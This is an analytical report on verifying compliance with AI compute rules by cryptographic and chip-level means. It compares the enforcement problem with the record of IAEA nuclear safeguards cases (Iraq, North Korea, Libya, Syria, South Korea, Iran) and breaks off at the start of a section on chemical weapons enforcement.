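# Detection and enforcement in cryptographically verified AI governance

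## What can a cryptographic compliance check show, and what can it not do?

Cryptographically verified AI governance is a family of proposals for checking that the developers of large AI models follow agreed rules, without making them reveal the models. A company or a state would prove its compliance using cryptography and security features built into computer chips, and the party checking the proof would learn as little else as possible. Researchers call this privacy-preserving verification. Governments may accept limits on their own AI industry only if they can check that rivals keep to the same limits. But no developer wants a rival's inspectors to read its training data, its code or its model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves).

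Most of these proposals regulate computing power, or compute. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and hardware on that scale is hard to hide and possible to count. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), but the developers supply the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the approaches of the EU, the UK and the US and found that none of them had set up an independent technical way to verify such figures. The US government revoked its reporting order in January 2025.

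Verification is meant to detect violations. Enforcement means deciding on and carrying out a penalty or restriction after a violation, or blocking the violation by technical means. The technical literature mostly does not cover enforcement.

### The check, step by step

A rule might require developers to declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP and submit it to a check. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how such a check could work, and much of the later literature builds on it. The design requires chips that keep a trace of their activity, developers that keep records of each run, and a register of who owns which chips.

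Before training starts, the developer writes down the settings of the run, including the random seed that fixes the initial weights, and the order of the training data. It then computes a hash of these records, a short string that would change if the records did and that nobody can use to recover them. Handing over the hash commits the developer to these records, because the hash of any different records it produced later would not match.

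Low-level software on each chip interrupts training at random moments to copy the part of the model's weights then in the chip's memory to the developer's own storage. It also keeps a hash of the copy where an inspector can find it. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. The snapshot can identify the training run because the data and settings almost entirely determine the weights, and a different, honest-looking run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones.

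Inspectors then visit a random sample of the developer's chips, or have them shipped to a neutral site. They compare serial numbers with the register, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit derives how many chips they need to see. If m is the length of the monitoring period in days and T the length of the run, the sample s for each period must satisfy

s ≥ (m/T) · log(1 − p) / log(1 − q), with q = (H/aTC) · (1 − e^(−fm)).

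Here p is the verifier's target chance of detection, H the compute threshold, a the number of operations one chip performs in a day, C the number of chips the developer owns, and f the number of snapshots a chip takes per day. The fraction H/aTC is the smallest share of the developer's chips that could complete the run in time, and the factor after it is the chance that a chip involved in the run took at least one snapshot during the period. So q is the chance that a chip picked at random carries evidence. For an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips (a standard AI chip of 2023), a threshold of about 10²⁵ FLOP, one snapshot every ten days and a 90% chance of detection within a month of the run's end, the formula gives about 770 inspections a year. The guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the threshold doesn't show a violation.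 Shavit also estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

Each hash found on a chip must match a declared run. The developer reports hashes of a full training transcript, which consists of the settings, the data in order, and checkpoints of the whole model saved at intervals. Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier picks only a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it retrains from the earlier checkpoint on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the later one. The match only has to be approximate, because hardware noise makes even identical runs diverge.

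The recomputation runs on a small cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer loads the real data and weights onto it. The cluster then checks that they match the hashes submitted earlier, reruns the chosen segments, tests whether the run obeyed the rule, and releases only the result.

Passing the check supports a fairly narrow claim that, with high probability, the declared records lead to the weights on the inspected chips and a run with those records complies. The science behind even this claim is unfinished. Researchers have used forged transcripts to break earlier versions of the segment test, and Shavit left the search for a provably secure version to later work. As a stopgap, he suggested that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, since a developer must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests it will face.

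### Proof of training, zero-knowledge proofs and attestation

Proof of training is the general name for records, fixed in advance by commitments, that let a verifier check how a model was trained. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) formally defines the part that concerns data as a series of tests that a developer passes with high probability if, and only if, it truthfully reported the model's training dataset. Under this definition, the tests must also take much less computation than the training run did.

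A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a jointly trusted cluster. It is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, and it reveals nothing else. A developer could therefore send the verifier a short proof that a computation followed the rules while keeping the computation private. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how this can work for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The trainer commits to a pool of permitted data and to the starting weights. A sampling procedure that the verifier can check selects the batches. For each training step, the trainer proves that the batch came from the pool, that the arithmetic followed the agreed procedure within approved tolerances, and that the step began where the previous one ended. The protocol then combines these proofs into one short proof for the verifier.

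The drawback is the amount of computation required. That protocol covers only a small set of added parameters, and the rest of the model stays fixed. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) judge zero-knowledge methods for training usually too slow to be practical. One system they cite takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and leading models are thousands of times larger.

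The third tool is attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement identifying its hardware and the software it is running. The chip signs with a key that the manufacturer fuses into it. Cloud companies already use attestation to assure customers that nobody has tampered with a rented machine. In a compliance check, it would let the verifier confirm that the snapshot software was running, but not whether the training was permitted.

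How much of this exists? Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement into four levels of readiness. The ratings for verification are these:

| Verification mechanism | Rating by Ansari, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres and chip plants | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation with existing commercial chips | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that withstands a state with the chip in its hands | Requires R&D |
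| Attestation of a whole workload inside a protected area of the chip | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D |
| Records from a separate, tamper-proof processor beside the AI chip | Requires R&D |
| Joint cryptographic approval before a run may start | Speculative |

"Near-term" means that engineering work remains but no basic research, and "requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings are based on one author's reading of the published literature, not on a panel of experts. By these ratings, the tool ready today is human inspection, which is the oldest and most intrusive, while the tools that would spare developers that intrusion are still in development. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips are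 in use.

The rating for proof of training may already be slightly harsh. Liu and Sharma, writing five months later, built a system that takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update, chains the fingerprints into a signed record, and replays randomly chosen steps. On a model of 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory, which is low enough to be interesting. But they designed the system to make published research more trustworthy, they tested nothing larger, and the fast version assumes that the trainer cannot reverse-engineer deliberately scrambled software running on the trainer's own machine. A state with a motive to cheat would try much harder to do that than a researcher competing on an academic leaderboard.

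### A failed proof, a refused proof and an undeclared run

Suppose all of it worked. The verifier could then meet three kinds of trouble, and they differ a good deal in what they establish.

A failed proof is an attempted compliance check that did not verify, whatever the cause. The recomputed segment may not match, the hash on the chip may fit none of the declared transcripts, or everything may match but the run breaks the rule. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish a false declaration from an honest declaration of a forbidden run. Such an honest declaration is close to a confession. A mismatch is weaker evidence, because broken hardware and software errors can also cause one.

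A developer can refuse to provide a proof by withholding the transcript or keeping inspectors away from the chips, which leaves them with nothing to recompute. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is itself an indication of guilt, and Baker and colleagues add that an agreement can define refusal as a procedural violation. This definition is useful because nobody then has to establish why the developer refused. The developer may have a legitimate reason, such as fear for its trade secrets, though that reason becomes weaker as privacy protection improves.

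An undeclared run is a run above the threshold that its operator did not report. The scheme can expose such a run only if it took place on registered chips, where it leaves snapshots that match no declared transcript and random inspection should find one. A run on chips unknown to the verifier leaves no snapshots or commitments to check, so the verifier cannot distinguish an operator with a hidden cluster from one that obeys the rule.

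A cryptographic proof covers only the data fed into it, and no advance in cryptography will change that. As Shavit notes, publishing hashed transcripts of its large training runs would not prove that a company had trained nothing else. Chips can also go unmonitored without anyone hiding them. Owners had bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips before 2023, many without the necessary security features, and some chips would need an exemption because they do other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit therefore limits the guarantee to chips that the developer allows the verifier to monitor.

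Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is roughly as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part is, because someone who wants to cheat needs only one way around the system and will choose the one least likely to be detected. If a developer can assemble an unregistered cluster, a flawless proof system for registered clusters adds very little.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

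The search for hidden hardware relies on older methods: satellite images, electricity records, sales records, informants and espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine the limits of these methods. They divide policing compute into three tasks: preventing rule violations on monitored chips, keeping newly made chips from slipping out of the system, and finding chips already outside it. They then consider how each task changes as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a violation.

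In this analysis, the first two tasks, overseeing monitored chips and tracking new ones, remain fairly tractable. Inspectors watch monitored chips one by one and, in the worst case, can cut the power to the building. New chips come from a handful of factories that depend on a single maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Finding hidden capacity becomes intractable first.

Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which corresponds to some 10,000 H100 chips. Sites of that size need cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment, which stand out on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled unit found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source project, whose image classifier recognised every facility above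 that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also applies only when nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult.

At the peak speed Shavit assumes for an H100, 10,000 of these chips would pass the example rule's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about twelve days. A cluster of 1,000, which satellites would probably miss, would need about four months. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, so both times would be longer, but a site too small to see from orbit could still break the rule within a year.

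Sales records narrow the search. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips counted by the research group Epoch AI, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Ownership records don't necessarily show where the chips are, however, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of them. If factories tracked every new chip from some date on, investigators would need to search for older chips only once, when the agreement begins.

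People may know about violations that satellites cannot detect. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work among their six layers of verification, and these need little new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many employees know about the violation and how loyal they are. Both sides can recompute a hash, but the accused can deny an informant's account or an intercepted message, and the accuser may be unwilling to show that evidence to anyone.

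### From the signal to the penalty

A signal of any kind is the start of a process with five links.

| Link | A regulator facing a company | States facing each other |
|---|---|---|
| Signal: evidence that something is wrong | Failed proof, refusal, or traces of an undeclared run | The same, often with secret intelligence added |
| Finding: an authorised body formally decides that a violation occurred | The regulator, with a possible appeal to a court | A treaty body, or a vote among governments |
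| Decision: someone with the power to respond resolves to do so | The regulator or a prosecutor | Each government for itself, or several in concert |
| Penalty: the choice of a measure | A fine, loss of a licence, criminal charges | Sanctions, export controls, matching non-compliance, force |
| Execution: the measure takes effect | Courts and police | The governments that chose it, at some cost to themselves |

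The cryptographic check supplies the first link, and only for hardware inside the scheme. It can make the second easier, because a finding based on a computation both sides can repeat is harder to dismiss than one based on an informant. It does not help with the other three. Chips that refuse forbidden computations would be a partial exception, because the same device would detect a forbidden computation and block it. Every other design leaves unanswered the question that the American strategist Fred Iklé put to arms controllers, "After detection, what?"

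Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the detection of a violation. Baker and colleagues also leave out enforcement, and cite the IAEA as a precedent for separating it from verification. The IAEA verifies compliance and refers apparent non-compliance to states, mainly by reporting to the United Nations Security Council. The responses they list that states might then make to a serious violator range from ceasing to comply themselves, through sanctions and the withdrawal of security guarantees, to cyber or military attack. Each response also hurts the state that uses it, so they hope that the threat will be enough.

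Within one country, most of the means of enforcing rules after a violation is detected already exist. A regulator can impose civil penalties, seek criminal ones, require companies to keep the records that a check needs, and compel a company that fails the check to answer for it. Domestic regulation lacks the detection step, so better cryptography would fill a real gap.

Between states, the order of difficulty is reversed. No authority stands above the parties, and the accused state may have a vote or a veto in the body that decides whether it broke the rules. A government can also cheat in ways a company can't, by pressuring several firms to contribute a few chips each to a secret run, or a chipmaker to build a back door into the snapshot software. When the culprit is a company, other states must still work out whether its government was behind the violation. Baker and colleagues suggest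 requiring the host government to report violations on its territory, so that failing to report one would count against it. That is sensible, but someone would still have to act on the additional signal this produces.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for such a treaty, have begun to talk. In September 2026 they agreed on what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement also included a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to share practices for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other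 promptly of serious incidents. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* gives a matching account taken from The Hindu.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that they agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains that promise, and quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

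None of these accounts mentions a duty to declare training runs, a body that could make a finding, or a penalty. An incident channel depends on self-reporting, as the compute figures do, because a government chooses what to send through it. Within the United States, the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers leading AI companies but also has no known binding enforcement.

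## What happened to states caught breaking nuclear safeguards?

Unlike the American and Chinese talks on AI, nuclear safeguards already include compulsory declarations and a body that can find a state in breach. Safeguards are the inspections and record checks the IAEA uses to verify that a state isn't turning nuclear material into weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept them. There have been few cases of breach, but they form the longest record of what governments do once they know that another government has cheated.

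### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, sets out the procedure. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states and usually meets five times a year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2024). It decides by majority vote, and no member has a veto. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it at once and must report the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

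Before a case gets that far, Agency staff ask the state to explain the discrepancy. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, considers the framework robust partly because it includes these steps. They also take time, and more time can pass after the finding because the Board has often decided separately whether to report it to the Council. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* objects that the Board has no such choice, because under the Statute it "shall" report. Findlay (2015) studied the Agency's handling of these cases in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* and concluded that none had followed the prescribed process.

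Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, writes that the Agency has no accepted definition of "non-compliance", but the model safeguards agreement lowers the burden of proof. Inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb, so under paragraph 19 the Board may report a state if the Agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. Carlson reads this as a standard of more likely than not, and the Agency must first investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers. A state that blocks inspectors can therefore be found non-compliant without proof that it built a weapon, much as refusing to provide a proof could count as a violation in the AI scheme of Baker and colleagues.

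The Agency can do little on its own after that. If the state fails to correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can curtail technical assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment that the Agency or its members supplied. On the Board's recommendation, the General Conference of all members can suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges by a two-thirds vote. These measures hardly hurt a state with its own nuclear industry, and a state can escape them by leaving the Agency. The Board suspended non-medical assistance to North Korea in June 1994, and North Korea left three days later.

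Only the Security Council can oblige every UN member to impose sanctions, or authorise force on the UN's behalf. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Governments can also impose their own sanctions, offer a deal or attack, whether or not this is legal.

The United States and China can both veto Security Council action, which none of the states the Board has reported could do. In that respect, enforcing an AI agreement against either country would be harder than enforcing nuclear safeguards has been.

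### The record in one table

Carlson counts six states that the Board had reported by 2022. One was Romania, whose new government asked for an inspection in 1992 to expose what the fallen communist regime had done. The table lists the other five, with two entries for Iran, and also includes South Korea, which the Board did not report.

| State | Finding by the Board | Report to the Council | Penalties and use of force | Outcome |
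|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | July 1991 | Trade embargo (in force since 1990), compulsory disarmament, air strikes in 1998 | Nuclear programme over in 1991; US-led invasion in 2003 |
| North Korea | April 1993 | April 1993, again in February 2003 | No UN sanctions on the nuclear programme until October 2006 | Freeze from 1994 to 2002; first nuclear test in October 2006 |
| Libya | March 2004 | March 2004, for information only | None after the finding; relief from US sanctions | Programme dismantled |
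| Syria | June 2011 | June 2011 | None from the Council; Israeli air strike in 2007, before the finding | Suspected reactor destroyed; questions still open years later |
| Iran, first finding | September 2005 | February 2006 | UN sanctions from 2006 to 2010, heavier US and European ones | 2015 agreement; US exit in 2018; Iran over the limits from 2019 |
| Iran, second finding | June 2025 | September 2026 | Israeli and US strikes, return of UN sanctions in September 2025, war from February 2026 | Almost no inspections; enriched uranium unverified |
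| South Korea | None (Board discussion in November 2004) | None | None | Case closed after cooperation |

### Iraq and North Korea

Inspectors visiting the sites that Iraq declared failed to detect the secret enrichment programme it was building. They learned the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council gave them far wider powers. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), written for the US Congress, notes how the war's aftermath exposed the limits of the safeguards system. The Council had already imposed a trade embargo on Iraq for invading Kuwait, and after the war it made disarmament a condition for lifting the embargo.

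*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes the Council's record over the following decade as impressive and disturbing. For some years its permanent members backed the inspectors in their confrontations with Baghdad. Then several of them wanted to trade in Iraqi oil again, and many supporters of the inspections concluded that Russia had changed sides. American leaders hinted that they would keep the sanctions until Saddam Hussein fell, even if inspectors declared Iraq free of banned weapons, which gave Iraq less reason to cooperate. By early 1998 Iraq had divided the Council enough to prevent military action. It went too far later that year and lost its supporters, but the successor inspection body still had no one in Iraq when Roberts wrote.

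The next dispute over Iraq led to the opposite error. In March 2003 the IAEA's Director General told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

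In North Korea, inspectors found evidence of a violation early. In 1992, laboratory analysis indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites and showed its Board American satellite photographs of them. North Korea refused access and announced that it would leave the NPT. In April 1993, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider its withdrawal but did not impose sanctions.

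China had made clear that it would not accept sanctions. According to Roberts, the Agreed Framework of 1994 was commonly seen as the only alternative to a war that neither China nor Russia would support. In this bilateral deal, the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors, and North Korea froze its plutonium production. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, declared its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council adopted its first sanctions against the nuclear programme five days after the test, thirteen and a half years after the finding of non-compliance.

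Part of the trouble, according to Roberts, was that other governments often doubted the evidence Washington showed them. Iklé had written in 1961 that proof of a violation must strike the public as authoritative and impartial. The Reagan administration failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using toxins known as "yellow rain", and the Clinton administration did not persuade critics that a factory it bombed in Sudan had made weapons. Roberts adds that other governments may find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to agree to penalties.

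A compliance proof that any government can recompute would resolve sincere doubts, but it would not persuade governments that use doubt as an excuse not to act. In North Korea's case, the decisive measurements came from the IAEA's own analysis rather than from an American spy agency, and China still opposed sanctions.

Roberts also finds that states care less about violations in distant regions. Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little concern about North Korea's cheating, and East Asian members showed little concern about Iraq's, because it did not put them at risk. A secret training run could divide the parties to an AI agreement in the same way if most of them regard it as a matter between the United States and China.

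### Libya and Syria

Libya decided to disarm before the Board found it non-compliant. Libyan officials opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003. That October, Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its weapons programmes. The Board found Libya non-compliant in March 2004, praised its cooperation and reported the case to the Council for information only. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions that year. When a state has already confessed, the procedure may do little more than put the violation on the public record.

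In Syria's case, force came before inspection. Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007. Inspectors reached the site in June 2008, after Syria had cleared away the ruins, and found uranium particles. Syria denied them a second visit. The Agency did not conclude until May 2011 that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor. The Board found Syria in noncompliance that June by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. The Security Council discussed the report but took no action, although it did act on Syria's chemical weapons two years later. The strike ended the suspected project in one night, but it also destroyed much of the evidence that a collective response would have needed.

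### South Korea's experiments

In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 and separated plutonium in 1982 without declaring either. The quantities were tiny, about 0.2 grams of uranium and 0.7 grams of plutonium, but the scientists had enriched some of the uranium to 77%, not far from weapons grade. In November 2004 the IAEA Board expressed serious concern, but it did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the UN Security Council.

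South Korea's alliance with the United States probably contributed to that leniency, though the public record doesn't show how much. There were also good reasons for it. The quantities were small compared with the kilograms needed for a bomb, South Korea opened its laboratories to inspectors, and the Agency saw no sign that the work had continued. But Romania also cooperated fully, and it was still reported in 1992 over roughly 0.1 grams of plutonium. Libya was reported despite cooperating too, though its programme was a serious attempt to obtain a weapon.

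Goldschmidt (2009), a former IAEA Deputy Director General, notes in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* that Iran tried to exploit the inconsistency between the Agency's treatment of its case and those of Libya, South Korea and Egypt. Goldschmidt (2008) had drawn on the cases of North Korea and Iran to propose that the UN Security Council adopt a generic resolution in advance that would apply to any state the Agency later found in non-compliance. Governments would have less room to favour a friend if they agreed on the rule before knowing which state it would apply to, but they could still protect the friend earlier in the process by voting against the finding of non-compliance.

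An AI agreement would face the same problem with small breaches. A company that runs slightly over a compute threshold and promptly admits it would resemble the South Korean case, and a regulator would have good reason to be lenient. The next violator can then cite that leniency as a precedent, unless the agreement states in advance which breaches count as minor.

### Iran's first finding and the 2015 agreement

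An Iranian exile group revealed hidden nuclear facilities in August 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) describes what followed. The International Atomic Energy Agency's investigation uncovered several violations, but its Board delayed reporting Iran to the UN Security Council because Tehran agreed with Britain, France and Germany in October 2003 to suspend enrichment. In August 2005 Iran resumed uranium conversion, the step before enrichment. The Board found Iran in noncompliance that September but again gave it more time. It reported the case in February 2006, after Iran restarted work on its centrifuges. Two days later Tehran announced that it would stop applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

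This time the Council acted, adopting six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, four of which imposed sanctions. Iran disregarded most of their demands. In July 2015 Iran, the Council's five permanent members and Germany concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and closer inspection, and the Council's earlier demands and sanctions lapsed in January 2016.

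The negotiators also found a way around the veto. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the Council would vote on a resolution to *continue* the relief from sanctions. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so bring back the old sanctions. Under this arrangement, known as snapback, no permanent member could use its veto to block enforcement. An AI agreement could borrow the idea, but the parties would first have to agree on a package of penalties, as the Council had done for Iran by 2010. Snapback would also help against a violator from a veto-holding state only if that state had agreed to give up its veto, as Russia and China did in Iran's case.

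The agreement began to fail while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits until July 2019 and then exceeded them step by step. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, the Council's president replied that a country outside the agreement had no right to invoke it.

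### The 2025 finding, the strikes and the return of sanctions

A second dispute had begun by then. From 2019 the Agency reported man-made uranium particles at three sites that Iran had never declared. Iran suggested that saboteurs might have contaminated them and accused the Agency of relying on inauthentic documents from Israel. The Board adopted five resolutions on the matter between June 2020 and November 2024 but made no formal finding in any of them.

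On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, as MyJoyOnline reported. The finding rested on Iran's failure to cooperate rather than on proof of a weapons programme. The Board did not yet report Iran to the UN Security Council, and the four Western governments behind the resolution called the delay a final opportunity. Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant. Inspectors had arranged to visit a plant at Isfahan on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning.

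The United States joined the attack just over a week later. Neither the Board nor the Council had authorised it, and the timing alone doesn't show that the finding caused it. The strikes ended most of the verification. The Agency withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. By September the Agency had lost track of Iran's stocks of nuclear material. Before the attacks, it had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Bombs typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, and enriching it to 60% takes most of the work needed to reach that level.

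Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. The Security Council failed to adopt a resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran, then rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay, and the earlier sanctions returned on 27 September. The reversed veto had worked as its designers intended, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They hold that the three European states had lost the right to trigger snapback and that the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme ended permanently on 18 October 2025.

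Iran responded to repeated Board resolutions by reducing what inspectors could see or by expanding its programme. After a resolution in June 2022, it made the Agency remove the cameras it had installed under the JCPOA. After another in November 2024, it ordered many advanced centrifuges into operation. It agreed on new inspection procedures with the Agency in Cairo in September 2025, then cancelled them in November, the day the Board passed its next resolution. An accused state can punish the verifier, and is usually the only party that can do so immediately. A government in an AI agreement could likewise respond to a finding by disconnecting its chips from the monitoring scheme, leaving the other parties with less information when they had to decide what to do.

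### Where the Iranian case stood in late 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the Agency stopped nearly all of its remaining inspections. In June the United States and Iran reached a preliminary deal. According to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), American officials read out draft terms under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. Within days the parties disagreed about inspections. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected his staff to visit the enrichment sites, but that Iran would allow this only after a final deal. By September the two sides were exchanging strikes again.

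The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding. It was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against (Al-Monitor, 2026), but Russia and China have no veto on the Board.

Russia and China had more power in the Security Council, where eight days later they vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of the experts who were to monitor the sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the 15 members supported it. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the sanctions committee had no chair and could not work, and that Russia and China had rejected eight proposed experts. Britain insisted that the sanctions still bound every UN member.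 It also compared the vote with Russia's veto of March 2024, which ended 14 years of expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea. A veto can thus weaken sanctions long after the Council has imposed them, because someone has to monitor whether states carry them out.

The Council met in October to discuss the referral. Russia denied that the meeting was legal and China criticised American policy, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality of nuclear* (2026). In a report of 13 November, the Agency stated that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. This does not establish that Iran has diverted any. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that inspectors had recently seen only the Bushehr power plant. Tehran told the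 Agency that inspections could not resume under the threat of American attack, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. On 29 November, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation demanded that the Agency first condemn the strikes.

### Would better detection have changed these outcomes?

Iraq before 1991 is the strongest case that earlier detection would have mattered. If inspectors had found its enrichment programme in the 1980s, other governments could have cut off its suppliers long before the war. Earlier detection might also have mattered in Iran, which concealed parts of its programme for some 18 years, and in Syria, where an inspection before Israel bombed the suspected reactor site in 2007 could have produced firmer evidence.

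Detection improved after Iraq. The Additional Protocol widened inspectors' access, and analysts learned to draw conclusions from microscopic particles, which is how the Agency caught the undeclared Iranian sites from 2019 on. But the Board then took more than five years to make a finding and another 15 months to report it. North Korea went on to test a nuclear weapon despite early and accurate detection. In these two cases, the evidence suggests that a better measuring instrument would have made little difference, because governments already had enough information to act but disagreed about what to do.

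The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 although inspectors had found no revived nuclear programme, and it left the JCPOA in 2018 although they had confirmed that Iran was complying. So in this record, inspectors' findings are a weak guide to what powerful states do, whether or not the inspectors find a violation.

Detection and penalties do seem to have helped in some cases. The Board's 2005 finding gave the Council a basis for its sanctions, which reinforced much harsher American and European measures against Iran's oil exports and banks, and the JCPOA followed. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said sanctions were instrumental in bringing its leaders to a deal. Libya had been under sanctions for years before it disarmed. The table also leaves out states that obeyed the rules because they expected to be caught, so its seven entries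 cannot show how often safeguards deterred violations.

It is harder to say how much the pressure contributed. Most of the sanctions on Libya concerned terrorism, and its talks opened the month the United States invaded Iraq. Historians still argue over whether the sanctions or the invasion mattered more. Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 while sanctions tightened, and accepted a deal only after the other side agreed that it could keep some enrichment. Both governments also expected sanctions relief in return for compliance. Libya received it, and so did Iran for a little over two years, until the United States withdrew it without any finding that Iran had broken the agreement.

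## What happened to states caught using or hiding chemical weapons?

The main chemical weapons cases began after people had been poisoned, and governments argued over who had done it, whereas in the nuclear cases they mostly argued over what a state meant to do with its uranium or plutonium. The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned making, keeping and using chemical weapons since 1997. Members must declare any they have and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

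### The powers in Articles IX and XII

The OPCW has a Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors, and two political bodies. All members meet in the Conference of the States Parties, and 41 of them sit on an Executive Council that handles compliance from day to day. *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes the Secretariat as supplying facts and the political bodies as judging them. The treaty is vague about who finally decides that a state broke it. Some negotiators wanted every government to judge for itself, and others expected the Council to decide. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council can decide if two-thirds of its members agree.

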